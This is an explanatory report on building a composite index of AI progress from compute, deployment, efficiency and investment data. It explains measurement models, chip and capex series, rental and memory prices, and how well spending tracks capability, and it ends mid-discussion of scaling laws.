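# Building a composite indicator of AI progress from compute, deployment, efficiency and investment data

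## What a composite indicator is and what "AI progress" can mean

A composite indicator, or index, is a single number computed from several series by a stated rule. A series is a set of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a company's quarterly spending. Governments and researchers build composite indicators for things that no single series captures, such as competitiveness and sustainability. Progress in artificial intelligence seems to be another candidate. Analysts publish figures on how many AI chips companies have installed, how much money investors have put in, how many people use the systems and how much a given task costs, and these figures need not change at the same rate. An index would combine them into one line on a chart, but the meaning of that line would depend on how the index's builder defines "progress".

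Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces, is probably the most familiar number of this kind. Suppose an economy produces only bread and haircuts. In the first year it produces 100 loaves at 2 dollars each and 10 haircuts at 20 dollars each, worth 400 dollars in total. In the second year it produces 110 loaves and 9 haircuts. Loaves and haircuts can't be added directly, but at first-year prices the second year's output is worth 220 plus 180 dollars, again 400, so output as a whole has not changed. The prices serve as weights, and one haircut counts as much as ten loaves because buyers pay ten times as much for it.

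The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites GDP as an indicator whose weights have a sound basis in economic theory, which statisticians have developed over some fifty years. There is no comparable basis for weighting measures of AI progress. Chips have a price, but no market sets their value relative to a one-percentage-point increase in the share of firms that use AI, so whoever builds the indicator has to decide how much weight to give each.

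The handbook's authors require a composite indicator to rest on "an underlying model" of the thing it measures, and they set out ten steps for building one:

1. Define the thing to be measured and its sub-parts.
2. Choose the series, and note whether each records an input, an output or a process.
3. Fill the gaps in the data, and keep a record of how unreliable each filled-in value is.
4. Study how the series move together before combining them.
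5. Rescale the series so that, say, chips and dollars become comparable, and deal with extreme values.
6. Weight the series and add them up, and decide whether a high value in one may make up for a low value in another.
7. Vary the earlier choices and see how far the result moves.
8. Break the index down again to find out which series drive it.
9. Compare it with other published measures.
10. Present the result in a way that does not mislead.

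The Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators is mainly for people who rank countries. It leaves two subjects that an index of AI progress needs for future editions, namely data over time and the relationship between "effect" and "cause" indicators. It also notes that one school of statisticians stops before step six, weighting and aggregation, because it regards any set of weights as arbitrary. The first step is to define what is being measured, under the heading "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". An index of AI progress already runs into difficulty at this step.

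### Four meanings of progress

People use "AI progress" to mean at least four things. One is growth in inputs, as when companies buy more chips, build more data centres and raise more money. Data on compute (computing work, or the capacity to do it) and most data on investment measure these inputs, although share prices also reflect what investors expect.

Capability is what AI systems can do, as measured by tests, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Efficiency is how little compute or money a given level of capability requires. If a company finds a way to run last year's best model at a tenth of the cost, efficiency has risen but capability has not. Deployment is how widely AI is used, which can be measured by the number of users and adopting firms, revenue, and the number of tokens processed. A token is the unit of text by which companies meter and sell AI services.

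Compute and investment data measure inputs, and deployment data measure use. Neither they nor efficiency data measure capability, which is what many people have in mind when they ask how fast AI is progressing. Capability can only be inferred from an index built from these data.

Mixing different meanings of AI progress in one index also makes the result hard to interpret. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, such indicators too often include both inputs and outputs, as when an innovation index adds research spending to the number of new products. The handbook recommends including only new products, or new products per unit of spending, if the index is meant to measure how well a country innovates. The same objection applies to an index that adds chips to efficiency. If a laboratory learns to do the same work on fewer chips, the efficiency series rises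 but the chip series may be held down, so the sum could rise, fall or stay the same.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, publishes one of the two well-known measures of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI works out how difficult each benchmark is from models that have taken several of them. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's later GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Some scores are probably too high because developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks.

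The ECI is valuable as a check on other data because it is calculated without any information about dates or compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, reports that estimated capability nevertheless rises linearly over time. If Epoch AI had included compute in the score, any later agreement between compute and capability would have been built in.

The other measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR estimates. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon finishes about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, linear growth in the ECI is exponential growth in the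 time horizon, so whether the same progress looks "steady" or "explosive" depends partly on the measure.

### A sum of parts, or symptoms of something hidden

Suppose the builder has the four kinds of data and wants one number. There are two quite different things the number could be.

The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income. *Formative versus reflective measurement models* (Coltman, Devinney and colleagues, 2008) gives it as an example of a formative measure, one whose components make up the thing being measured. Human development in this sense does not exist apart from the index, so when a component changes, human development changes by definition.

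In a reflective measure, by contrast, the thing being measured causes the readings. The classic example is a thermometer. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of thermometers that are each slightly inaccurate. Because the same temperature drives them all, a statistician can infer it from what their readings have in common. The temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it. Epoch AI treats capability in this way when it compares the ECI to an IQ test, in which many scores reflect one underlying ability.

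Written out for four series x₁ to x₄ on a common scale, the formative index is

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

where each w is a weight. The reflective model has one equation for each series:

x₁ = λ₁C + e₁, x₂ = λ₂C + e₂, and so on.

C is the hidden variable. Each λ is a loading, which is how far that series moves when C moves by one unit, and each e is everything else that moves the series. The index is then the best estimate of C. (Coltman and colleagues add a disturbance term to the formative equation as well. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, explains that the term stands for causes nobody has measured, and that a plain weighted sum without it is strictly a "composite". The plain sum is the version meant here.)

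This affects the choice of series first. In a formative index, every series is part of the definition, so leaving out deployment changes what the index measures. The series need not move together, and one that moves differently from the rest may be the best reason to have an index. When the series are instead symptoms of one underlying quantity, they are more or less interchangeable. Dropping one of five good thermometers loses some precision, but the other four still measure temperature. If one thermometer doesn't move with the others, its readings are suspect.

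In the formative case, the weights are a judgement about what matters. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, a paper on psychiatric diagnosis, calls this "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or an authority decrees what counts. In the reflective case, the weights depend on how closely each series follows the hidden variable, which the builder estimates from data.

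An index builder can easily switch from a formative model to a reflective one without noticing. Principal components analysis, a popular technique, derives weights from how the series move together. *Use and Misuse of PCA for Measuring Well-Being* points out that this implicitly assumes a reflective model, but the OECD handbook nevertheless lists the technique among its weighting methods. A builder who applies it to a formative index gives a low weight to any part that moves independently, however important that part is.

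"Error" also means different things in formative and reflective indices. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) leaves error terms out of the formative model, on the assumption that each indicator is measured precisely. Kruasom is more careful, and seems right, in saying that the sum may be exact while the figures that go into it are inaccurate. If an analyst overestimates the number of installed chips by a fifth, part of that error carries into the index. Inaccurate figures are the only kind of error the data can bring into a formative index, but a reflective index can contain error even when the figures are accurate. Suppose a company accurately reports its spending on data centres, and a third of it went on land at inflated prices. The figure is correct as a component of total spending, but that third is error if the figure is used as a symptom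 of capability.

Nearly all existing AI indices are formative. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, by Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University, scores 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups. A panel of experts supplied the default weights, but users can change them. Adjustable weights make sense for a formative index, though they would not for a thermometer. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* surveys nine indices. The seven that produce an overall score all rate countries. These scores may be useful to a ministry, but they do not measure how much AI as a whole has advanced since the previous year.

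Compute may be both a cause and a symptom of AI capability. Companies use chips to train models, which makes compute a cause, but they may also order more chips because their last model did well. Kruasom describes a model that allows for both, called MIMIC ("multiple indicators, multiple causes"), which separates the causes of a hidden variable from its symptoms. He also warns that a good statistical fit does not show the direction of causation.

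Research on intelligence supports this warning. Scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists have long explained this by one general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues propose instead that separate abilities help each other grow, without a common cause. In their simplest versions, the two theories predict exactly the same correlations. Something similar could easily be true of AI, where better models attract users, users bring revenue, revenue pays for chips, and chips train better models. Four series linked in this way would rise together, and a statistician could extract a "hidden variable" from them even if none existed.

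### Three invented cases

In an invented example, a formative index takes the plain average of four series (chip purchases, investment, use and efficiency), each of which starts at 100. A reflective index uses the same series to estimate the capability of the best model available.

In the first case, a company buys so many chips that the purchase series doubles to 200, but the chips stand idle because the new data centre has no power. The formative index rises to 125. This is correct, because purchases are part of the index's definition of progress. If a builder finds the result absurd, the fault is in the definition, and the builder can count chips in operation instead. The reflective index should not move. *Formative and Reflective Models*, a short note on the distinction, states that acting directly on one indicator should have no effect on the hidden variable.

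In practice, some of the jump ends up in the estimate, a little under a quarter of it with four equally reliable series and independent errors. If the money for the chips also appears in the investment series, as it may well, and that series jumps by the same amount, the share approaches half. Adding series helps only if they do not all reflect the same purchase.

Next, a laboratory matches the most capable models of the day with a tenth of the compute. The efficiency series rises from 100 to 1,000, and the formative index, which averages the four series, rises to 325. If the builder had instead multiplied the four series and taken the fourth root, the index would have risen to about 178. The index should rise, but the size of the rise depends as much on how the series are combined as on what the laboratory achieved.

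The reflective index should not change, at least on the day, because the best model available can do what it could do before. But the link between compute and capability has changed, and a builder who keeps the old link will score this laboratory's model far too low. Larger laboratories may then apply the same method to ten times the chips, and capability could jump with no new purchases. The index should show that jump when it happens, but it would not if it still used the old loadings.

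In the third and hardest case, capability stalls while use doubles. The formative index rises to 125, which is again correct, because doubled use is a real change in the world even if the models are no better. The reflective index should stay flat but very likely won't, because three of its four symptoms rise for reasons unrelated to new capability. Firms take time to adopt a new tool, so the extra use may be a late response to models from two years ago. Companies also buy chips to serve the new customers, and the revenue attracts investors. More data of the same kinds would only make the wrong result look more certain, so test scores are needed to detect the stall.

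### Capability as the hidden variable

From here on, "progress" mostly means capability, treated as a hidden variable about which compute, investment, deployment and efficiency data may provide evidence. One reason to prefer this reading is that other measures of capability can contradict the index. If the index rises through a year in which the ECI and the time horizon stay flat, it has failed, or at least the discrepancy needs a lot of explaining. No outside measure could contradict a plain sum of the components in this way.

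The formative reading remains legitimate. An electricity planner, or a ministry measuring AI activity in the economy, has good reason to count a doubling of use as progress, whether or not the newest model beats the last one. Such an index needs a stated purpose and published component weights, and it should not be presented as a measure of capability.

The contrast between the formative and reflective models is less clean than the equations suggest. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) argues that every measure is formative, because someone forms it from observed indicators, and also reflective, because a more complex reality lies behind it. On this view, users of the formative model may mistake their formula for the reality, while users of the reflective model assume that a single quantity lies behind the indicators when there may be several. Treating capability as a single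 quantity is open to the second criticism. Epoch AI itself describes a model that scores 155 overall because it performs like a 160 model in mathematics but less well elsewhere.

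## How compute and spending on it are measured

Spending on compute is the quantity of compute that companies buy multiplied by its price. Analysts and statistical offices publish series for all three, but hardly any are direct counts. Chip makers often don't disclose exact sales figures, and cloud companies negotiate most rental prices privately. The largest buyers report their capital expenditure (capex, spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) without separating AI from the rest. Using these series as evidence about capability therefore requires knowing how their publishers produce them.

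### Installed chips

The main public estimate of how much AI hardware exists comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips of each type a company has sold, then converts them into "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and a chip with twice its peak rate of 8-bit operations counts as two H100-equivalents. In January 2026 the worldwide total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

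Epoch AI estimates that this total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, and that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that additions to the total, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, the total's growth will gradually fall towards that rate, so anyone building an indicator who still assumes 3.3 at the end of 2026 is probably assuming too much. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

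The database is quarterly, and how far it lags depends on when each chip maker reports. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an estimate of Google's chip shipments for July to September came out on 4 November 2026. Nvidia's latest results at about that time covered a period ending in July.

The same shipments show why the unit matters. The number of Google chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are faster. Measuring in H100-equivalents instead of chips captures this difference. But H100-equivalents leave out the speed of the memory and of the links between chips, which often matters more than peak operations per second when a model is running (inference). Epoch AI has built a second measure that takes these speeds into account. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6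 times in a year, against 2.6 times for plain computing capacity.

The total also includes chips that have been sold but are not yet in use, and it covers the whole industry. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories don't use most of this compute, so the total may be a poor guide to how much goes into the best models.

### The training compute of single models

Training compute, the number of operations that went into training one model, is closer to what an index of capability needs. There are two common ways to estimate it. If the developer publishes the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens, then

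training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, to take invented numbers, needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

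Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 90 days and achieves 40% of that peak. The total is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders rarely know the share of peak achieved, and if it were 30%, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI collects estimates of training compute for individual models. The inputs for these estimates are missing for the closed models of 2026, whose developers sell access but keep the internals secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not seem to have published parameter counts, numbers of training tokens, or the number of chips and days used for the final training run. There is also no public breakdown of compute between the first stage of training, on text, and later reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The formula that multiplies parameters and tokens by 6 covers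 only the first stage, so even a leaked parameter count would not be enough to calculate the total.

Someone building an indicator can fall back on a developer's total compute. Epoch AI publishes year-end estimates of this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, with 90% intervals. The estimates are useful, but developers divide their chips between training, experiments and serving customers, and the split can change a lot from year to year.

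Another substitute is the computing capacity of the largest single data centre, because a bigger site makes it easier to train a bigger model. Epoch AI dates the start of the current race to August 2024, when SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 launched, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. It rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Because the measure tracks only the record, it can't fall, and it stays flat until a larger site opens.

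### Power

Electricity use seems to be an independent check on the chip counts. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the chips need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide power draw in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

The check is weaker than it looks because the total power in Epoch AI's chip data is calculated by multiplying the estimated number of chips of each type by a power figure for that type. An error in the chip count therefore carries over into the power series. Estimates for individual sites are less prone to this problem because they can draw on satellite images and building permits, but they are published irregularly and mostly cover the largest sites.

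Measuring compute in watts also understates its growth, because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power grew around fourfold a year, so each watt did about a third more work than the year before.

### Company capex

The most often quoted spending series is the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. They are the largest "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centres. All four publish accounts about four weeks after each quarter ends.

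Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports total capital spending of $207 billion for July to September 2026, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion of this, more than twice as much as in the same quarter of 2025. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting, gives $75.8 billion for Amazon, $45.2 billion for Microsoft and $35 billion for Meta.

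Other counts differ slightly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports over 210 billion dollars for the quarter and over 515 billion for the first nine months of the year. A Turkish tally, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, reports 496.7 billion for the same nine months, up 93% from the year before. The gap is probably due to leases. The lower figure counts purchases of property and equipment, while some companies' headline capex also includes long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. An index can use either definition, but switching between them partway through would distort measured growth.

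Companies also say what they expect to spend, which gives a forward-looking series with no delay. In Fitzgerald's table, the four companies' plans for 2026 add up to at least $640 billion in January, $720 to $745 billion in July, and $720 to $740 billion in October. The October decrease came from Microsoft, which lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so it doesn't indicate that Microsoft wanted less compute.

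The share of the total that is for AI is harder to determine. Business Standard calls the whole 207 billion "AI-related", but that figure matches the companies' total capex, so the label can't be right for Amazon, which also builds warehouses.

### The Federal Reserve note and official statistics

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) mentions the warehouses. The note, written by staff of the US Federal Reserve Board, collects public data for tracking AI's effect on the economy. Its conclusions are not the Board's. It comes with a data file and is probably the closest thing to a ready-made list of inputs for a composite indicator of AI progress.

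Soto and colleagues sort their series into three categories, which follow the order in which economists expect a "general-purpose technology" such as electricity to spread:

- Capabilities and costs: METR's time horizon, the price of leading chips per unit of computing speed and of memory speed, and Korean export prices for semiconductors and memory.
- Firm investment and adoption: the capex of large technology companies (with Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave added), US data-centre construction, US investment in computers, US semiconductor production, an estimate of what AI investment adds to GDP growth, and the share of firms that use AI.
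- Productivity and labor: output per hour in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI, unemployment and labour-force participation by age, and layoffs and job openings.

In July 2026, they judged that the US was in a build-out phase. Investment was booming, but effects on jobs were still confined to a few exposed groups.

The note has two warnings about capex. First, capex includes spending unrelated to AI. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the gross value of property and equipment at Amazon, the largest spender. Second, hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres from other companies, so their capex may understate the build-out more and more. There is no reason to expect these opposite errors in the level to cancel out. The leases may be the worse problem for an index, which mostly uses growth rates, because a rising share of leases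 lowers capex growth every year, while unrelated spending doesn't affect growth if its share stays constant.

Two official US series, along with capex, track the data-centre build-out. Each month the Census Bureau publishes the value of private data-centre construction, with a lag of about a month. This is an early signal because buildings go up before servers are installed, but most of a data centre's value is in its equipment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) covers the equipment in its quarterly figure for investment in "computers and peripheral equipment", which it first estimates around four weeks after the quarter ends and later revises. Soto and colleagues describe the build-out as still growing rapidly in July 2026.

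The BEA's figure includes ordinary office computers. One way to exclude them is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count all investment above it as AI. In an invented example, if the trend leads to 150 billion dollars and actual investment is 250 billion, the AI part is 100 billion. If the trend should have been 10% higher, at 165 billion, the AI part is only 85 billion. Soto and colleagues point out that the old trend becomes less relevant each year.

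The three investment series can also diverge. If capex keeps rising while construction levels off, companies may have run short of sites or power, or moved their money into software and running costs, and the data alone don't show which.

Soto and colleagues present their series side by side, without putting them on a common scale, weighting them or combining them into an index. They add series together only to estimate AI's contribution to GDP growth, using weights from the national accounts. A category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP times its growth, so a category that makes up 1% of GDP and grows 5% in a quarter adds about 0.2 percentage points to the annualized growth rate (1% × 5% × 4).

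This estimate would be a poor input for a measure of how much compute there is, because it subtracts imports. When a US company buys a foreign-made server, investment and imports rise by the same amount, so GDP does not change even though the company has a new server. Investment before imports are subtracted would be a better input.

### Rental prices

People have only recently been able to look up the price of compute. The usual measure is the cost of renting one graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, for one hour. At least three companies now publish daily or near-daily prices, and they sample different things.

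FX News Group's *ICE, Ornn plan to launch GPU compute futures contracts* reports that Ornn's index draws only on completed deals ("printed transactions") and covers Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and RTX 5090 chips. Silicon Data measures on-demand rates, the prices for renting a chip immediately without a long commitment. For its H100 index, which began in May 2025, Silicon Data (2025) collected 3.5 million prices from rental platforms. It adjusts for differences in hardware, since machines with the same chip may not be equally useful.

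The newest entrant is Platts, a price-reporting service better known for oil, gas and electricity. Its owner, S&P Global Energy, announced 16 daily US price assessments in December 2026. They cover on-demand and "interruptible" access to four Nvidia chips (H100, H200, B200 and B300), priced both in dollars per GPU-hour and in dollars per million tokens of output. Interruptible access is usually cheaper because the provider may take the chip back. Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* gives 4 December as the starting date, though the company's release uses that date for an accompanying weekly report. Platts gets its prices from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The price series is still too short to show a trend.

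The measured price of renting a chip depends on which prices are sampled. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of neocloud transactions, at $2.74 an hour, with advertised rates, which had a median of $3.53. The advertised median, drawn from only 36 listings, was 29% higher for the same chip in the same week.

Spot prices, for renting now, also differ from contract prices, for renting over months or years. Platts covers only spot prices so far and plans to add forward ones. Large AI developers tend to commit for longer, so they may not pay spot prices. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* describes a Chinese offer of 84,000 yuan a month for an H100 server on a five-year lease, when a one-year lease elsewhere in the country was offered at 87,000.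 The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys neoclouds and their customers about contract prices. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* introduces its public index of one-year H100 contracts, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains how the firm blends such surveys with posted prices.

All these publishers have a commercial interest in their numbers. Ornn sells its data, and the exchange operator ICE plans to use Ornn's index to settle futures, contracts that pay out according to a later price. CME Group (2026) announced that similar futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indices would launch on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. DRW, a trading firm that part-owns Silicon Data, could in principle trade contracts based on those indices. SemiAnalysis helps AI laboratories find chips to rent, and checks its survey against deals it is arranging. Platts relies on sellers,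 who presumably prefer high prices. None of this shows that the prices are wrong, but anyone building a composite indicator should prefer an index with a published method and compare at least two indices.

There is less doubt that rental prices rose in 2026. Using Ornn's data, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found in October that H200 rents had risen 160% since January, B200 rents 120% and H100 rents 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

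### Turning dollars into compute

When prices move this much, growth in spending can be a long way from growth in compute. The conversion is a division:

growth in quantity = (1 + growth in spending) ÷ (1 + growth in price) − 1

As a hypothetical example, if spending on compute rises 77% in a year and the price per unit rises 20%, the quantity of compute rises 47.5% (1.77 ÷ 1.20 = 1.475). Subtracting 20 from 77 gives 57%, which is too high because the buyer also pays the higher price on the additional units.

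The calculation assumes that all the money is spent on compute. If chips made up 60% of spending in the first year and 54% in the second, because land and power connections took a larger share, spending on chips rose by only 59% and the quantity bought by about 33%.

A builder can also easily choose the wrong price. Dividing the same 77% by the rise in H200 rents would give a 32% fall in compute, while Epoch AI finds that sales of new computing power are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Rents are the wrong price because they reflect the current scarcity of existing chips, whereas capex mostly buys new chips, which do more work than old ones.

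Purchase prices are a better match, provided the builder adjusts for performance, because the price of compute can fall even when every chip's price rises. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* tracks vendors' asking prices for servers with eight GPUs. These work out to $68,035 per GPU for the B300 and $40,555 for a new H100, so the newer B300 costs 68% more. If it does 2.5 times as much work (an assumed figure), each unit of compute costs about a third less.

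The conversion can also be reversed to give a rough estimate of how prices changed. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' capex rose about 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the compute they bought grew by a factor of 2.5, the price per unit must have fallen by about a quarter (1.84 ÷ 2.5 = 0.74). This estimate is crude because the 2.5 covers the whole world and is an average since 2024, and capex includes the warehouses. But it agrees in direction with the long decline in chip costs that Soto and colleagues report, and it suggests that the 20% price rise in the invented example would be unusual for new chips.

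### Memory prices

Memory could still push up the price of compute. AI chips need large amounts of fast, high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, and Soto and colleagues describe it as a growing bottleneck as models get larger. They track its cost with the Bank of Korea's export price indices for semiconductors and for DRAM, the standard type of working memory. Korean prices are a sensible measure because two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, account for roughly 70% of the world's DRAM and most high-bandwidth memory.

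If memory makes up 30% of the cost of a server and the price of memory doubles, the server costs 30% more. The same capex then buys 23% fewer servers (1 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.77), and so 23% less compute.

The Korean series is monthly, official and free, and the Bank of Korea has no stake in the price of AI chips. But DRAM also goes into phones and laptops, so the index may move for reasons unrelated to AI. The commercial alternatives aren't obviously more specific to AI. Ornn publishes spot prices for DRAM and flash memory. *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* lists a memory index among Silicon Data's products, but this memory index tracks GDDR6, a type common in graphics cards, and not high-bandwidth memory.

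In the table, delay means the time from the end of the period to first publication. Some of the delays are approximate.

| Series | Frequency | Delay | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity (Epoch AI) | Quarterly | One to three months | An estimate from sales, and sold chips may stand idle |
| Training compute of single models (Epoch AI) | With each new model | Weeks, or never | Developers of closed models keep the inputs secret |
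| Data-centre power (Epoch AI) | Irregular | Varies | Totals depend on the same chip counts |
| Chip rental prices (Ornn, Silicon Data, Platts) | Daily | A day or less | Samples miss many private contracts, and publishers have a commercial interest |
| Hyperscalers' capex | Quarterly | About four weeks | Includes non-AI spending and misses many leased data centres |
| US data-centre construction (Census Bureau) | Monthly | About a month | Leaves out the servers |
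| US investment in computers (BEA) | Quarterly | About four weeks, then revisions | Includes office computers |
| Korean memory export prices (Bank of Korea) | Monthly | About two weeks | Covers memory for all uses |

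## Whether spending on compute is a sign of progress

Companies spend more on compute almost every quarter, and it is tempting to read this as evidence that AI is getting better. That inference needs four premises:

1. More spending buys more compute.
2. The compute goes into making better models.
3. More compute makes models more capable.
4. The link is stable enough that an observer who sees spending rise can tell how far capability has risen.

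The inference could fail even if the first three premises are true. Together they mean that spending raises capability, but an index builder has to estimate capability from spending. That works only if the other causes of capability have small effects or rise and fall with spending.

### From dollars to compute

More spending buys more compute, but the amount spent is a poor guide to how much more. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) estimated the computing capacity of the United States over a long period. They multiplied each year's investment in computers by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, added up the years and subtracted depreciation. Almost all of the growth in capacity came from the falling price of computing speed, so spending figures alone would miss most of it.

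Higher spending now accounts for a larger share of the growth in compute. The four largest buyers' capex rose 84% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while sales of new computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add up, the rise in capex accounts for very roughly two-thirds of the growth in sales (ln 1.84 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.67), and cheaper compute accounts for the rest.

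The share of computer spending that goes to AI also changes. Douglas and Verstyuk assume a constant share, but they doubt this assumption. Nvidia's revenue equaled 1% of US investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

Another complication is that spending is a flow and compute is a stock. For example, a company might own 100 units of compute, then buy 100 more in the first year and 80 in the second, at constant prices. Its spending falls by 20% in the second year, but its compute grows by 40%, from 200 units to 280. An index based on the latest quarter's capex would show a decline despite this growth. The builder should add up past purchases and subtract the chips that have gone out of use.

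Some planned spending on compute never happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from The Economist on US data-centre projects. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years came to 85 billion dollars. That is about an eighth of what the four largest buyers planned to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have not so far broken the link between planned spending and compute. They cast more doubt on announced spending than on spending recorded in company accounts.

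### Where the compute goes

A developer can use its chips for the final training run of a model that it releases, for experiments, or for serving customers. Only the final run counts toward a model's training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. The rest went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce the weights of a public product. Similar splits seem to hold for Chinese developers and for OLMo 3, an openly published family of models. These splits exclude the compute used to serve customers, which isn't part of R&D.

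Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for R&D. If 10% of the R&D compute goes to the final training runs of released models, those runs get 6 units. The developer then doubles its compute to 200 units, but use grows so fast that serving customers takes 140. R&D still has 60 units, and the final runs still get 6. The developer is spending much more on compute, but none of the added compute goes to the final training run of its next model.

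If the developer instead raised the share for final runs from 10% to 20%, training compute would double with no new spending. A rising share may partly explain why the training compute of leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year over a long period, faster than the world's stock of AI chips has grown recently, but the share can't keep rising forever.

Developers use experiments to find better training methods, so experiments improve models indirectly and with a delay. Part of the R&D compute now runs AI models that help with the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A smaller part of R&D compute has other purposes, such as safety work. Globaia, a site that compiles AI data, cites Anthropic's measurement that 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work in one week of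 July 2026. Anthropic counted work that helps both safety and capability as capability, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute not rising with spending. It was a much better model than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI has found that it probably took less compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. The company's total compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so most of the added chips must have gone to other work.

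OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a cruder example. For safety reasons, the company paused some of its training in August and training of its most capable models in September. Construction under existing contracts, and payments for it, could continue during the pauses. The capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for July to September was still about 84% higher than a year earlier. OpenAI isn't one of the four, though it rents compute from some of them, and the pauses were short. But a longer pause would probably not show up in the capex data for several quarters either, because companies commit to buildings and chips long before they use them.

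Spending on compute is only a loose sign of progress. Much of the compute goes directly or indirectly into improving models, but outsiders can't see how developers divide it among uses, and developers can change that division faster than they can build a data centre.

### What more compute does for a model

The case that compute improves models rests mainly on scaling laws. Researchers train models of the same design at several sizes and record the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The results usually fit a curve of this kind:

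loss = floor + a ÷ computeᵇ

The floor is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that the researchers estimate. If b were 0.05 (an invented value), each tenfold increase in compute would cut the remaining removable loss by about 11%. Because each cut of the same proportion requires multiplying the compute, the return on each extra dollar falls steeply as spending grows.

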